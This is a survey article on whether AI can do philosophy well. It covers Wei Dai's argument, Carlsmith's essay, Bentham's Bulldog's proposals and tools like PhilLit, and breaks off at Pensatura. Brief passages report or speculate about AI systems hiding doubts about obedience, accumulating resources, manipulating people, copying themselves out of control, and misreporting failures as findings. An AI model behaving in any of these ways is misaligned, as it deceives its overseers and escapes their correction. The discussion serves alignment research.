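# Using AI to do philosophy

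## Why AI may need to be good at philosophy

Philosophers ask what makes an action right, which beings are conscious and how a rational agent should choose. They can use AI as a tool, for instance to look for objections to an argument, or they can hand over the research itself, along with decisions that depend on the result. Both uses are difficult because most philosophical questions are unverifiable, meaning that no proof, experiment or later event will show whether an answer is correct. Mathematicians and weather forecasters mostly deal with verifiable questions.

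Much of the discussion goes back to Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography and digital currencies who has written about AI safety for many years. Dai believes that a good long-term future depends on answering hard philosophical questions correctly, that advanced AI will play a large part in answering them, and that nobody yet knows how to make an AI good at philosophy.

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai describes philosophy as the attempt to answer confusing questions, meaning those for which people have no established method. He connects this with a weakness of machine learning systems, which often do badly on inputs unlike their training data but produce an answer anyway. A person in the same position can notice the confusion and start to reason, for example about whether insects or learning algorithms should count morally. Such reasoning seems to work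 on almost any kind of problem, but it is very slow, and people have argued over some questions for thousands of years without settling them.

Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is, how people should solve its problems, and what counts as progress in it. Philosophical competence is how good a person or an AI is at solving those problems.

Dai calls philosophy in a sense the opposite of mathematics. A proof ends a mathematical dispute, perhaps after a few rounds of finding and repairing flaws, but there may be no limit to how many rounds a philosophical dispute needs. He compares philosophy to a theoretical machine, described by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, that can rewrite its own output. The machine solves a problem if it eventually stops rewriting and its final output is correct, but someone watching it never knows whether the current output is final.

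### The argument step by step

The argument starts from the decisions that capable AIs will face. Dai imagines an AI that is loyal to its user at a time when events move too fast for people to follow. It has to choose allies, bargain with other AIs, judge whether AI systems can suffer, and decide whether to grant a request that might harm the person who made it. These choices depend on open questions in ethics, consciousness studies and decision theory, the theory of rational choice. The AI cannot simply leave them to the user, who may be no good at philosophy either.

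Some philosophical mistakes could be permanent. Dai's example is a technology that lets people lock in their present values, which many might do to show loyalty to a religion or an ideology. In the discussion under *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024), a critic asked why bad philosophy deserves more worry than bad economic policy, which can also look good to the people judging it. Dai answered that a society can probably recover from bad economic policy. He also expects developers to optimize some AIs for persuasion, and doubts that people will know how to defend themselves against persuasive but wrong philosophical arguments.

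Nobody can describe good philosophical reasoning as exactly as mathematicians can say what a proof is, or even as well as scientists can say roughly how evidence bears on a theory. So nobody can tell an AI developer precisely what to reward. A computer can check an AI's mathematical proof line by line if it is written in a formal language, but no program can check a theory of consciousness that way.

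Dai concludes from this that training may carry AI far ahead in mathematics, coding and science while its philosophy lags. Developers can push hard on scientific ability because experiments, simulations and real-world outcomes help correct mistakes. They also have a financial incentive to do so, since the market pays for technical ability. In June 2026, Dai discussed whether the lag is inevitable with Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They also discussed whether a good future requires people to converge in philosophy or only requires well-designed institutions, a question that casts doubt on the whole argument.

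Dai argues that training a model on existing philosophy might not get around the problem, because it could miss parts of how philosophers reason. Philosophers propose ideas and arguments, evaluate existing ones, and, in response to past arguments, gradually change the unspoken habits of mind that govern both activities. A model might learn to evaluate arguments, and a developer could then search for those it scores highest. Learning to propose ideas and arguments is much harder because there are few examples, and the gradual change in habits leaves no record to train on. Leaving out both might be harmless, but Dai says nobody could be confident of that without a better understanding of metaphilosophy.

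One reader suggested building many models of philosophical reasoning and trusting them once they agree with one another and with human reasoning kept out of the training data. Dai objected that the models might all fail on a class of problems that nobody has thought of yet, so nobody would know to test them on it.

In January 2024, Dai compared AI doing philosophy to AI generating images of hands. Image generators at the time produced good landscapes, but they also produced people with four or six fingers. Hands are hard to learn because they take many poses, hide behind objects, and occupy a small, blurry part of most photographs. Good examples of philosophy are also scarce, and much of the text labelled "philosophy" is no help. Philosophy also lacks three advantages that hands have: anyone can spot a bad hand, anatomists understand hands completely, and a developer who needs more pictures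 can take more photographs.

Dai later added that AI-drawn hands had become a lot better, although several leading models of 2025 still could not count fingers. Shown a picture with eight fingers, three answered ten and another answered twelve. The improvement does not refute the comparison, because Dai had said from the start that hands were probably not a hard problem in the long run. It does not support the claim about philosophy either, because that claim is based on the missing feedback, and the hands are only an illustration.

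### The ways out

In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), Dai listed the ways in which things could still go right:

- People solve the important philosophical problems in advance and program the answers into the AI.
- People solve metaphilosophy, so that they understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program the method into the AI.
- The AI learns philosophical reasoning from humans, or uses simulated humans to do the philosophy.
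- Humanity agrees to halt technological progress after AI arrives but before it settles space, and spends thousands or even millions of years on a "long reflection", perhaps with help from AIs.
- AIs remain corrigible, meaning that they accept correction from their users, and enough users care about philosophy to keep the questions open until someone answers them.

Dai thinks that each of these could easily go wrong, given competition between developers, the difficulty of coordinating, and the ways people reason badly in unfamiliar conditions. A reader called this an argument from lack of imagination. Dai answered that when people look for solutions for a long time and every plausible one seems hard, that is evidence that the problem is hard. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because almost nobody else was looking, by Dai's own account in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023).

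The longest exchange concerned corrigible AI. The writer of a newsletter on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend) was most hopeful about this route, because a corrigible AI could later help its overseers with metaphilosophy, and asked why anyone should work on metaphilosophy now. Dai replied that metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem, so an AI that is weak at philosophy will be little help with it while speeding up everything else. He also worried that an AI that keeps asking its overseer questions might corrupt the overseer's values by doing so. The newsletter writer expected AIs to have roughly the human mix of abilities, and noted that a great deal of philosophical writing is freely available online. Dai granted that AIs might become able to do philosophy, as humans did, for reasons nobody understands. But he questioned how anyone without an account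 of good philosophy would know whether the AI was helping or leading them astray.

The critic admitted having no answer to that beyond general optimism. Dai accepts that there is a significant chance that humanity gets lucky and that a pretty good future needs less philosophy than he fears, but he thinks it would be unwise to rely on that.

More recently, Dai has focused on calling for a pause in AI development that would last decades. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, a running page of brief posts, he suggests that defending against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy. He adds that this may take at least several decades, judging by progress in the philosophy of mathematics and in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether any are true.

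### Alignment against competence, and problems that leaders cannot see

Dai also suspects that alignment and philosophical competence conflict. Philosophers have not settled what values are, so a philosophically competent AI should be unsure too, and it then cannot be certain that serving humans is right. If objective moral truths exist, the AI ought to follow them where they conflict with what its users want. A careful AI might decide to gather resources and keep its options open until it has worked out the answer, which is roughly what Dai thinks a careful human should do.

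Training for obedience would then tend to penalize good philosophy. The AI might settle on the view that there are no objective moral truths because that view causes the least trouble. It might profess uncertainty but never apply it to its own values, or it might begin to doubt that it should obey and hide this. Dai presents this as a recent and tentative thought, and it assumes a single system whose philosophical beliefs affect its actions. One reply is that some systems could do philosophical research without acting on the results, while others follow instructions without attempting philosophy. This would weaken the conflict if developers built AI that way, but it is unclear whether it would remove the conflict, and the person who proposed the separation was also unsure.

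Company leaders are unlikely to hold back a product over the worry that AI may be bad at philosophy. In *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and so are unlikely to allow an AI to be deployed while the problem remains open. An illegible problem is one they cannot easily see or understand, so they may allow deployment anyway. Solving a legible problem therefore brings deployment closer, which leaves less time to work on the illegible ones. By this reasoning, explaining an illegible problem well enough to make it legible is almost as good as solving it. Dai includes AI philosophical competence in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), both because AIs will help with safety research and because people and AIs might make philosophical errors afterwards.

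This reasoning has a weak premise, because leaders under competitive pressure might deploy an AI even if they understood that it carried a substantial risk of catastrophe. In that case, making problems legible would do little to delay deployment. Dai himself mentions another counterargument, from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that work on currently legible problems can build the skills needed for obscure ones later.

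### Objections to Dai

The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that philosophy is one science among others. In his view, it differs from physics or mathematics no more than they differ from each other, and its methods are not special. If so, whatever makes AI good at the other sciences should also make it good at philosophy. Dai challenges this by arguing that philosophy has no equivalent of axiomatic set theory or Solomonoff induction. Axiomatic set theory states explicitly what mathematicians may assume. Solomonoff induction gives science an idealized rule for learning, which gives more weight to simpler hypotheses and updates those weights on the data. Both are imperfect, but Dai sees nothing similar in philosophy.

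This does not show that Williamson is wrong about philosophy, since researchers can do excellent work in a field that nobody has formalized. For AI, though, how we classify philosophy matters less than whether mistakes in it get exposed. An AI that gets arithmetic wrong will soon fail at some task, while an AI with a mistaken theory of moral obligation may never encounter anything that reveals the mistake. And if AI research moves very fast, even a small difference in pace between fields would open a wide gap.

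A related objection is that AIs will become competent at philosophy by default. They can learn from the existing literature and from human graders, and people will not hand over power to an AI they know to be incompetent, just as they would not employ one as a mathematician if it could not do mathematics. Dai mostly replies that he is uncertain about this, and that the uncertainty leaves substantial risk. The comparison with mathematics holds only if people would notice the incompetence, and he doubts that they would.

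Others find the project too broad to act on. In the discussion under *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, a critic who was then building a company complained that anyone who thinks hard enough about any problem ends up at "metaphilosophy", and that a category that contains everything is usually a sign of confusion. The critic also argued that people reason badly over long abstract chains without regular contact with reality, claimed to have learned more from raising money and building technology than from reading, and thought extinction was the more urgent danger. Dai asked for philosophical questions that building a company had cleared up. The critic named practical decisions and a better understanding of personal values, but no philosophical problem that anyone had solved this way. On urgency, Dai replied that extinction is not the worst outcome, since people might survive into a dystopia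 run by an AI that is aligned in some narrow technical sense.

The complaint about breadth is still partly justified. Dai names smaller tasks, such as looking for what philosophical problems have in common or finding an explicit method for one class of them. But in the same 2023 post he admitted making little progress alone and asked readers how to attract others.

The same critic also doubted that there is a correct metaphilosophy. Humans may just reason from their instincts and surroundings, with no right way to do philosophy, much as there are no right preferences. Dai called this "definitely a possibility" and wished that more people would study it. Another participant suggested that this possibility may make human work on the question more important. A sufficiently capable AI might discover a correct method unaided, but if none exists, no amount of intelligence will find one, so people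 need to work out which ways of reasoning they endorse before they delegate to something smarter than themselves.

### Carlsmith's narrower case

Joe Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026) starts from that possibility. Carlsmith is a philosopher who works at Anthropic, but he wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He uses "human-like philosophy" to mean philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection, whether or not it is objectively correct.

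Philosophers, on his account, extend concepts to unfamiliar cases. For example, a philosopher might propose that knowledge is justified true belief, then test this on cases in which a person's belief is justified but true only by luck. The philosopher gives weight to both intuitions about cases and the simplicity of the principle, and adjusts the principle and the intuitions until they fit together, a state called reflective equilibrium. AIs will have to do a lot of this, since they will have to apply concepts like "honest" and "harmful" to situations that no human has faced. There may be no uniquely correct way to do it. Different people could start from the same moral practices and reach different verdicts on whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments, and still care a great deal that the extension be their own.

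Carlsmith splits the challenge into capability and disposition. He expects capability to come by default, because a superintelligence would understand human-like philosophy better than humans do. But it might come late, and earlier systems that help with safety research may need it sooner. His main worry is disposition, meaning whether an AI that can reason this way actually will. This could be harder to secure than good forecasting. A developer can grade old forecasts against what happened and learn from the result, but can't grade ethical answers against a later consensus in the same way, because the consensus might be wrong.

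Carlsmith's main example is manipulation. Everyone can agree that brainwashing is manipulative, but emotional rhetoric is a harder case, and an AI that predicts people's reactions far better than any advertiser will face such cases constantly. Often it can't just ask people, because the situation may be too complicated to explain or there may be no time. The AI may also predict that people will say yes to one phrasing of the question and no to another, so it has to decide what counts as manipulation before it can ask. Carlsmith thinks it would be an existential catastrophe if AIs ended up systematically manipulating humanity.

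Carlsmith disagrees with Dai about how much people must work out before they build advanced AI. In his view, they do not have to solve ethics or consciousness first, or even know what procedure would solve them, but they do have to take the next few steps well. An AI does not need subtle philosophy to recognize that it is forbidden to kill people or copy itself out of its owner's control, and many philosophical mistakes do little harm. So Carlsmith would first build AIs that do not go rogue, then use them to work on the finer questions. Manipulation is an exception and a problem for his plan, because those first AIs will already be in a position to manipulate the researchers who rely on them.

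The research he proposes mostly extends existing alignment work. Developers would collect excellent examples of people extending a concept in a live situation, rather than in academic papers, and recruit the best available human judges. They would train related skills, such as the calibration of a good forecaster. They would also let AIs reflect on their own principles under safe containment, then inspect both the conclusions the AIs reach and their reasoning. They would use AI help throughout. One commenter warned against building reflective equilibrium into the goal, since some philosophers reject it as a method.

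Dai replied that the essay understates the difficulty. Human feedback is slow and expensive, human judgments may become unreliable once a superhuman system optimizes against them, and methods for supervising such systems have so far been underwhelming. An AI could also look competent while missing some important part of human philosophy. If AIs came to surpass people at most things but not at philosophy, it might be too late to stop, unless the AIs recognized this weakness and its implications.

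Finally, Dai asks whose philosophy the AI should learn, and dislikes both of the options he sees. Developers could impose their own tradition on everyone else without consent, or they could have AIs reproduce the whole range of human philosophies, much of which must be wrong because they contradict one another so much. Carlsmith treats Dai's question as the same as whose wishes an AI should serve, and takes no stand on it.

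## Proposed ways to make AI good at philosophy

Dai's argument leaves open whether anyone could build an AI that is good at philosophy. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that it is possible. The blogger wrote this guest post in mid-2026 as a visiting scholar at Forethought, but it presents personal views, not the group's.

Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. This estimate is a personal judgment with no calculation behind it. Bentham's Bulldog also thinks AIs would likely get closer to the right answers than humans do, even if they never reached them.

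Philosophy needs few experiments, which is one reason for optimism. A person can think about Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about how to choose when someone has already predicted the choice, without a laboratory. If AI progress becomes very fast, philosophy mostly will not have to wait for physical equipment as the empirical sciences will. This affects how quickly AIs might make progress in philosophy, but Bentham's Bulldog accepts that it does not show they would be good at it.

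Another reason is that people already know things they cannot verify. They know that stars still exist after they leave the visible universe, and that the universe did not begin five minutes ago with a false appearance of age. Bentham's Bulldog thinks philosophers also know harder things, such as that logical positivism (the view that unverifiable statements about the world are meaningless) is false. Developers could plausibly copy whatever allows people to know such things.

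Perhaps people have moral knowledge only because moral facts are facts about people, such as what they would value after ideal reflection. Bentham's Bulldog replies that this cannot explain knowledge about the nature of time or the existence of God, and that it would make an AI's task easier, since what people would value under other conditions can be verified. The claim that this can be verified is doubtful, because nobody can put a person through ideal reflection and observe the result.

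An AI might also need to be conscious to see why pain is bad. Bentham's Bulldog answers that AIs will learn human intuitions from their training data, and that if they don't, people could build conscious AIs to do the moral thinking. But an AI that has only learned its intuitions from humans may be unable to tell which are mistaken. To build a conscious AI on purpose, developers would need to know which systems are conscious, which is itself an unverifiable question.

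Finally, a world with superintelligent AI would have a vast supply of intellectual labor for inventing better methods. Bentham's Bulldog admits that inventing such a method may require the ability the method is supposed to create. Dai raises a similar objection to asking corrigible AIs for help with metaphilosophy.

If none of this works, developers might still get improved versions of today's models. Bentham's Bulldog thinks current models answer philosophical questions better than most undergraduates but worse than doctoral students, and expects later models to become somewhat better than the best human philosophers at raising objections and stating claims precisely. They would probably still disagree, as philosophers do. Bentham's Bulldog thinks most of the potential value of the future depends on several hard questions that such models would not settle, but would still prefer these models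 to the decision-makers we are likely to have otherwise.

### Competence by default

The simplest proposal is to train AI for general intelligence and expect philosophical competence to come with it, as it did in humans. Evolution favored a general ability to reason, which people later used for philosophy, even though solving philosophical problems had not helped their ancestors reproduce. Bentham's Bulldog adds that developers will select for clear thinking more directly than evolution did. But they can do so only if they know what to reward, which is the difficulty Dai describes.

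Human evolution shows that a process that rewards practical success can produce creatures that do philosophy. It is weaker evidence that they do it well, because people have to judge their own philosophy with the faculties that evolution gave them.

Bentham's Bulldog also raises the possibility that better reasoning only makes beliefs more consistent. An AI that starts from the premise that only beings with language matter morally could reason without error, conclude that neither dogs nor newborn babies matter, and end with a consistent but terrible view. A human would reject the premise because of what it implies about babies, but that requires an intuition about babies that the AI may not have.

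The intuitions that help an AI answer verifiable questions might also help it answer questions that can't be verified. Bentham's Bulldog is unsure whether they will, while Carlsmith expects philosophical ability to come by default. To improve the odds, Bentham's Bulldog suggests training AIs not to give sloppy philosophical answers and writing tests of philosophical ability, both of which require someone to grade the answers.

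### The escalating ladder

Bentham's Bulldog thinks that recognizing good philosophy is generally easier than producing it. For example, most people who read Derek Parfit, a leading moral philosopher, can see that his work is very good, but few of them could produce anything like it. The escalating ladder is a plan for exploiting this difference.

Human philosophers first design tests and use them to grade a generation of AIs. Developers modify the AIs to earn higher grades, until the AIs are somewhat better than most human philosophers. Those AIs grade the next generation, which grades the one after it, and so on. The plan resembles scalable oversight, a family of methods for supervising AIs on tasks that the supervisors could not do themselves.

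The judges are supposed to grade skill, whatever the conclusion. A Kantian, who thinks some acts are wrong however much good they do, should give high marks to a skillful defense of utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. A conclusion counts against an AI only if it is so bad that the reasoning must have gone wrong, such as that the Earth is flat. In practice, skill and conclusions are hard to separate. A philosopher who distrusts intuitions about cases may see a weak argument where another sees a decisive counterexample.

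How far the ladder goes depends on how far above its own level a judge can recognize quality. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the human judges have a skill of 100 points and that every judge can recognize work up to 10 points above its own level. Five rounds then add 50 points. If the margin instead halves each round, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total never reaches 20.

| Round | Skill if the margin stays at 10 | Skill if the margin halves each round |
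|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 120 | 115 |
| 3 | 130 | 117.5 |
| 4 | 140 | 118.75 |
| 5 | 150 | 119.375 |

Bentham's Bulldog grants that the margin might run out, but would be a bit surprised if it stopped abruptly, since people can recognize work above their own level in other fields too. But a gradual decline would also stall the ladder, and developers might not notice, because in both columns every judge finds the next generation better than itself and there is no exam with known answers to measure by how much. The judges could also mistake persuasive writing for good reasoning, in which case each round would make the AIs more persuasive. A commenter on the post in Forethought's newsletter doubted the premise, finding it "not at all obvious" that people are better at recognizing good philosophy than at doing it.

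Different ladders might also lead to different philosophical views. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that an ideal Kantian may be neither better nor worse at philosophy than an ideal utilitarian, but hopes that enough skill in philosophy reveals the truth, as enough skill in biology reveals that evolution is true. However, biologists had fossils and breeding experiments to correct them, and the ladder has no similar check.

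AI judges might also favor work that resembles their own. They would then reward each new generation of models for imitating them, and the models would stop improving. Developers could test for this bias by including human papers that philosophers agree are excellent. But this test works only at the lowest skill levels, where humans can still tell which work is better.

Tests on other kinds of work give a further reason for caution. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. AI judges of philosophy might still succeed, because the ladder requires them to recognize good work, which may be easier than doing it.

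But models can also misjudge their own results. An earlier account of Epoch's tests, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. GPT-6 Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. In general, the AIs did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than at tasks that require judgment, as grading philosophy does.

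In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to discover a machine learning technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, and they warn in the subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise". Researchers can refute such a claim in machine learning by measuring the improvement. It would be much harder to detect that an AI judge of philosophy was overrating work by models of its own generation.

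### Carl Shulman's plan

Bentham's Bulldog considers another plan arguably the most promising, and credits it to Carl Shulman, who researches the long-term effects of AI. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs, each under a different epistemic constitution, a set of rules for forming beliefs. The constitutions might differ in how much weight they give to intuitions, whether they favor intuitions about particular cases or about general principles, and how they balance simplicity against fit with the data. Developers would then test the AIs on verifiable questions from mathematics, the physical sciences and forecasting. They would put the unverifiable questions to the AI that does best and trust its answers.

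Suppose an AI under constitution A relies heavily on intuitions about particular cases, while an AI under constitution B prefers simple general principles. Each answers 940 of 1,000 verifiable questions correctly. The developers then ask whether it is right to let one person suffer an hour of agony to spare a billion people a mild headache. The first AI says no, because it seems plain that headaches cannot outweigh agony. The second says yes, because the simplest principle it can find is to minimize total suffering. Their equal test scores give the developers no reason to believe one over the other.

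A narrow win would hardly help. If the second AI had answered 950 questions correctly, that might be because simple theories do well in physics, but morality need not be simple. Bentham's Bulldog recognizes both this problem and the possibility that getting ethics right depends on starting from the right intuitions.

Bentham's Bulldog hopes that superintelligent AIs will have better intuitions than people do, because they should be free of familiar human biases, such as people's tendency to neglect the scale of a problem they can't picture. A defender of B could say that A's answer reflects this bias, since nobody can picture a billion headaches. But calling the intuition a bias assumes that B is right. A defender of A would reply that the number is irrelevant, because no quantity of mild headaches is as bad as agony.

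Developers could instead combine the views of several high-scoring AIs, so that the oddities of any one constitution do less damage. This may be a sensible way to act when nobody knows the answer, but the developers would still not know whether A or B was right.

A reader commenting on Forethought's newsletter objected that good reasoning about verifiable questions may differ from good reasoning about unverifiable ones. Bentham's Bulldog had written that the plan gets about as close to the right answers as anyone can. The reader disagreed, arguing that if the two kinds of question differ in relevant ways, people can think carefully about the differences and adjust for them.

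Someone replied that the AIs should also have to correctly answer unverifiable questions on which people are already confident. In the invented example, developers might ask whether it is wrong to torture someone for fun, but both AIs would say that it is, so the tie would remain. The reader thought the extra questions were an improvement but also wanted people to ask whether an AI's basic rules of reasoning are plausible in themselves. Anyone who marks some philosophical answers as right has used some method to decide that, and needs to defend the method. This seems correct, but it means that people must evaluate philosophical methods directly, which the plan was meant to avoid.

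Another reader rejected the idea that philosophy advances without evidence. We believe that distant stars still exist because physicists have a well-tested model, in which the edge of the observable universe depends only on how fast things recede and how fast information travels. If all unverifiable questions worked like this, Shulman's plan would look better, because skill with evidence would carry over to them. Philosophy would also be less likely to outpace the experimental sciences. The reader says that ethics works the same way, but does not name a moral theory that anyone has tested similarly.

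People would also need reasons to believe the winning AI. Shulman said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that society may need to do a lot of work on its ability to trust, verify and test AI advice. He wants that ability to spread faster than AI propaganda.

### Writing down the method

In *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, Thane Ruthenis tries to define philosophy, whereas with the ladder and Shulman's plan, developers try to get good philosophy without defining it first. Ruthenis thinks the lack of precise definitions is the main obstacle to automating philosophy or wisdom. The essay won a prize in a 2024 competition on automating both, run by the research group AI Impacts.

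On this account, the core of philosophical reasoning is discovering new ontologies. Ruthenis uses "ontology" to mean a set of concepts that divides a subject into parts that people can study mostly separately. Chemists have atoms, molecules and reactions, and economists have agents, resources and trades. A good ontology is much simpler than a full description of its subject, allows accurate predictions, and works for nearly every case. Phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning materials released, failed the last test. Some materials lose weight when they burn, but metals gain it, so phlogiston had to have positive mass in some cases and negative mass in others.

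Ruthenis takes the formal version from the researcher John Wentworth. Let L₁, L₂ and so on be the detailed facts about a system, and let H be a short summary of it. H is a good summary if

P(L₁, L₂, … | H) = P(L₁ | H) × P(L₂ | H) × …

at least approximately. In words, once you know H, learning one detail tells you nothing more about the others. If the details are the movements of small patches of a spinning gear, then one patch's movement reveals a lot about the next. But if you already know how fast the gear is turning, it adds nothing.

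Most thinking uses an H that someone has already found, as when engineers turn a reactor design into instructions for manufacturers. Ruthenis reserves the term "philosophical reasoning" for finding H in the first place. This seems to involve generating many possible divisions of a subject and discarding most of them, using unknown shortcuts to keep the search manageable.

If the definition is right, people could measure success in philosophy, teach the method and look for algorithms that carry it out. The definition fits the history of physics and economics, which began as parts of philosophy and became separate fields once they had workable concepts. In those fields, researchers can also use predictions to test whether the concepts are any good.

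Ethics fits the formula less well. Ruthenis would start from people's moral reactions and look for the general values behind them. Someone who dislikes stealing, killing and making people cry may find that their underlying value is to avoid hurting people. The same procedure could then cover a whole society, but someone has to decide whose reactions to include, and Ruthenis suggests that a society might leave out violent criminals. Ruthenis acknowledges that this decision involves a judgment about what ought to be, and treats it as a choice of data. Much of moral philosophy is a dispute about that choice, and the formula cannot settle the dispute because it starts from data someone has already selected.

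Ruthenis defines wisdom separately, as the ability to predict how well one's own reasoning will work. For example, to someone reading at one in the morning, another fifteen minutes seems harmless. A wise reader remembers that the same thought once led to reading until dawn, and goes to bed. This kind of wisdom is easier to test than ethics, because its predictions can be checked against what happens.

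Ruthenis also argues that AI would be competent at philosophy by default, because dividing the world into separate subjects makes planning easier, so any efficient general intelligence would learn to do it. This conclusion follows partly from Ruthenis's definition of general AI, which requires the ability to discover new abstractions. Even a competent AI might not protect its users from their own philosophical mistakes. Depending on how its developers designed it, an AI told to solve world hunger could carry out the plan its users had in mind, work out what they would want after more thought, or insist that they think harder first.

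In 2024 Ruthenis was very skeptical that language models could help, arguing that they had learned abstractions from people and could not derive new ones. Models at the time were much weaker than today's. Ruthenis placed more hope in research on the mathematics of abstraction, which might produce algorithms that help people find new ontologies.

### Agreement between methods

Bentham's Bulldog would use several methods and trust them where they agree, since agreement between very different methods would be evidence that their answers are correct. That evidence is stronger the more independent the methods are.

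Suppose five AIs each have a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If their errors are independent, there is about a 17% chance (0.7⁵) that all five are right and about a 0.24% chance (0.3⁵) that all five are wrong, so unanimous agreement favors the shared answer by about 69 to 1. If all five absorbed the answer from the same books, they will agree whether or not it is true, so the odds are only 7 to 3, the same as for a single AI.

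Real AIs would fall somewhere in between. Developers train them on much of the same human writing, and Bentham's Bulldog relies on this to argue that AIs without consciousness could pick up human intuitions. Different epistemic constitutions would lead the AIs to weigh those intuitions differently, but the intuitions would still come from largely the same texts. Separate ladders would all start with human philosophers, who share much of their education. Dai's earlier objection applies too, since AIs that agree on every familiar problem might all fail on a kind of problem that nobody has thought to test.

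The calculation also assumes that each AI is right more often than not. If each had only a 30% chance of being right, the odds would be 69 to 1 that a unanimous answer was wrong. Developers can measure an AI's accuracy on verifiable questions, but they would have to assume that it carries over to unverifiable ones.

Agreement among AIs would be more impressive if copying from the training texts could not easily explain it. Developers could remove a philosophical debate from those texts and see whether several AIs reached the same conclusion without it, or look for conclusions that the AIs share although most of the texts reject them. A common training method might still explain the agreement, for example if the developers had all rewarded their AIs for the same style of argument.

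## Tools for reasoning and philosophical research, and how well they work

Nobody has fully carried out any of these plans. The tools available in December 2026 mostly help people with parts of philosophical work, though a few produce whole arguments or papers.

### Forecasts, scenarios and public information

Forethought's *Design sketches* (February 2026) propose three tools that would help people understand their situation and decide what to do, and suggest how to start building them.

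One tool would give forecasts on request. If a user asked how good British AI will be in two years, it would turn this into several precise questions, explain how these might differ from what the user meant, look up how often similar things have happened, and estimate probabilities. Forethought considers current AI forecasters comparable to strong human ones, but their confidence does not reliably match their accuracy, and they often fail to detect when a question is unlike anything in their training.

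Another tool would do scenario planning. The user would describe a situation and a possible action, and the system would run hundreds of simulations of the people and organizations involved. In each run, a "game master" model would judge what follows from their decisions. The user would see which outcomes are common and where a small change makes a large difference.

For any news story, the last tool would use public information, such as financial disclosures and past behavior, to suggest why a company or politician acted as they did.

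Developers can improve forecasts by scoring them once the outcome is known. Scenarios are harder to check, because nobody can test a scenario about 2030 until then. Forethought suggests running the system on historical situations, but concedes that this would not fully distinguish insight from a story that is only coherent. Explanations of motives can be impossible to check when the relevant information is private.

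These tools would help with the factual parts of philosophical arguments. Someone deciding whether to support a ban on factory farming needs to know how it would affect food prices and the number of animals on farms. A good forecast could help them estimate those effects, but not decide how much animal suffering matters compared with more expensive food. Simulated scenarios might help a little more by supplying unusual cases for testing moral principles. It would not matter much if a scenario were a poor prediction, because a test case only has to be possible. None of the tools would help much with questions such as what knowledge is or whether numbers exist.

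### Searching and mapping the literature

PhilLit writes literature reviews, a task closer to philosophers' daily work. Its developers, the philosophers Himmelreich and Meyer, introduced it in February 2026 in *Can AI Write a Useful Philosophical Literature Review?* on Daily Nous, a news site for the philosophy profession. The user enters a topic, and PhilLit writes an overview of 3,000 to 4,000 words, organized by debates and positions, with an annotated bibliography. The software is free, but it runs on Anthropic's Claude models, and users who pay Anthropic by usage spend $9 to $13 per review on average.

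PhilLit searches only academic sources, such as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and PhilPapers, an index of philosophical writing. It then checks every author, title, journal and page number against bibliographic databases and removes any detail it cannot confirm, so a reference may have a missing volume number but not an invented one.

These checks guard against fabricated references, a common fault of general chatbots, but not against misleading summaries of real articles. For example, a review could cite an article correctly but attribute to a philosopher a view that the philosopher was attacking. The people who most need an overview are the least likely to notice such a mistake, because they don't know the literature.

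Himmelreich and Meyer say they do not know how good PhilLit's reviews are. When they announced it, they were preparing two studies in which philosophers would judge reviews, including some on topics the philosophers already know well. Himmelreich and Meyer intend the reviews as a starting point for reading and do not want people to paste them into papers.

*The purpose of philosophical AI will be*, an essay from AI Impacts, describes a 2024 pilot study that used AI to organize philosophical writing on a larger scale. The essay presents this as an alternative to having AI write philosophy, because the writer did not expect foreseeable language models to do that well enough to interest anyone. The writer extracted philosophical positions from 1,025 open-access articles, aiming to establish a minimum for what automation can do in philosophy without speculating about future systems.

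One advantage of extraction is that people can check the results against the text. They can usually tell whether an article defends free will by reading it, even though they can't verify whether free will exists. A map of positions could help philosophers find neglected views or see that two debates overlap, but they would still have to decide which positions are right.

Models seem to work less well for finding out what philosophers think. Shi and Haupt, in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, tested whether seven language models could reproduce the individual views of 277 professional philosophers. Views on different questions were far more strongly correlated in the models' answers than they are among real philosophers. For example, a model might predict that a philosopher who believes in God rejects physicalism, the view that everything is physical, though some philosophers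 believe in God and accept physicalism. Anyone using such a model to survey the field would miss unusual combinations of views, which may be the ones most worth examining.

*Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) describes software for examining one's own position. It displays the assumptions behind an answer and the answers that would follow from different assumptions. Five students who had taken at least one philosophy course used it while writing a short essay on a question they had chosen. One said it picked out lines of reasoning they would not have thought to look for. The trial is too small to show whether such a tool generally improves people's philosophy.

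### Pensatura and formal proof

Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros want AI to do the philosophy itself, and have built a working prototype called Pensatura. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay 2026) describes the goal as "philosophy on demand", meaning philosophical judgment that is very good and fast enough to inform important decisions.

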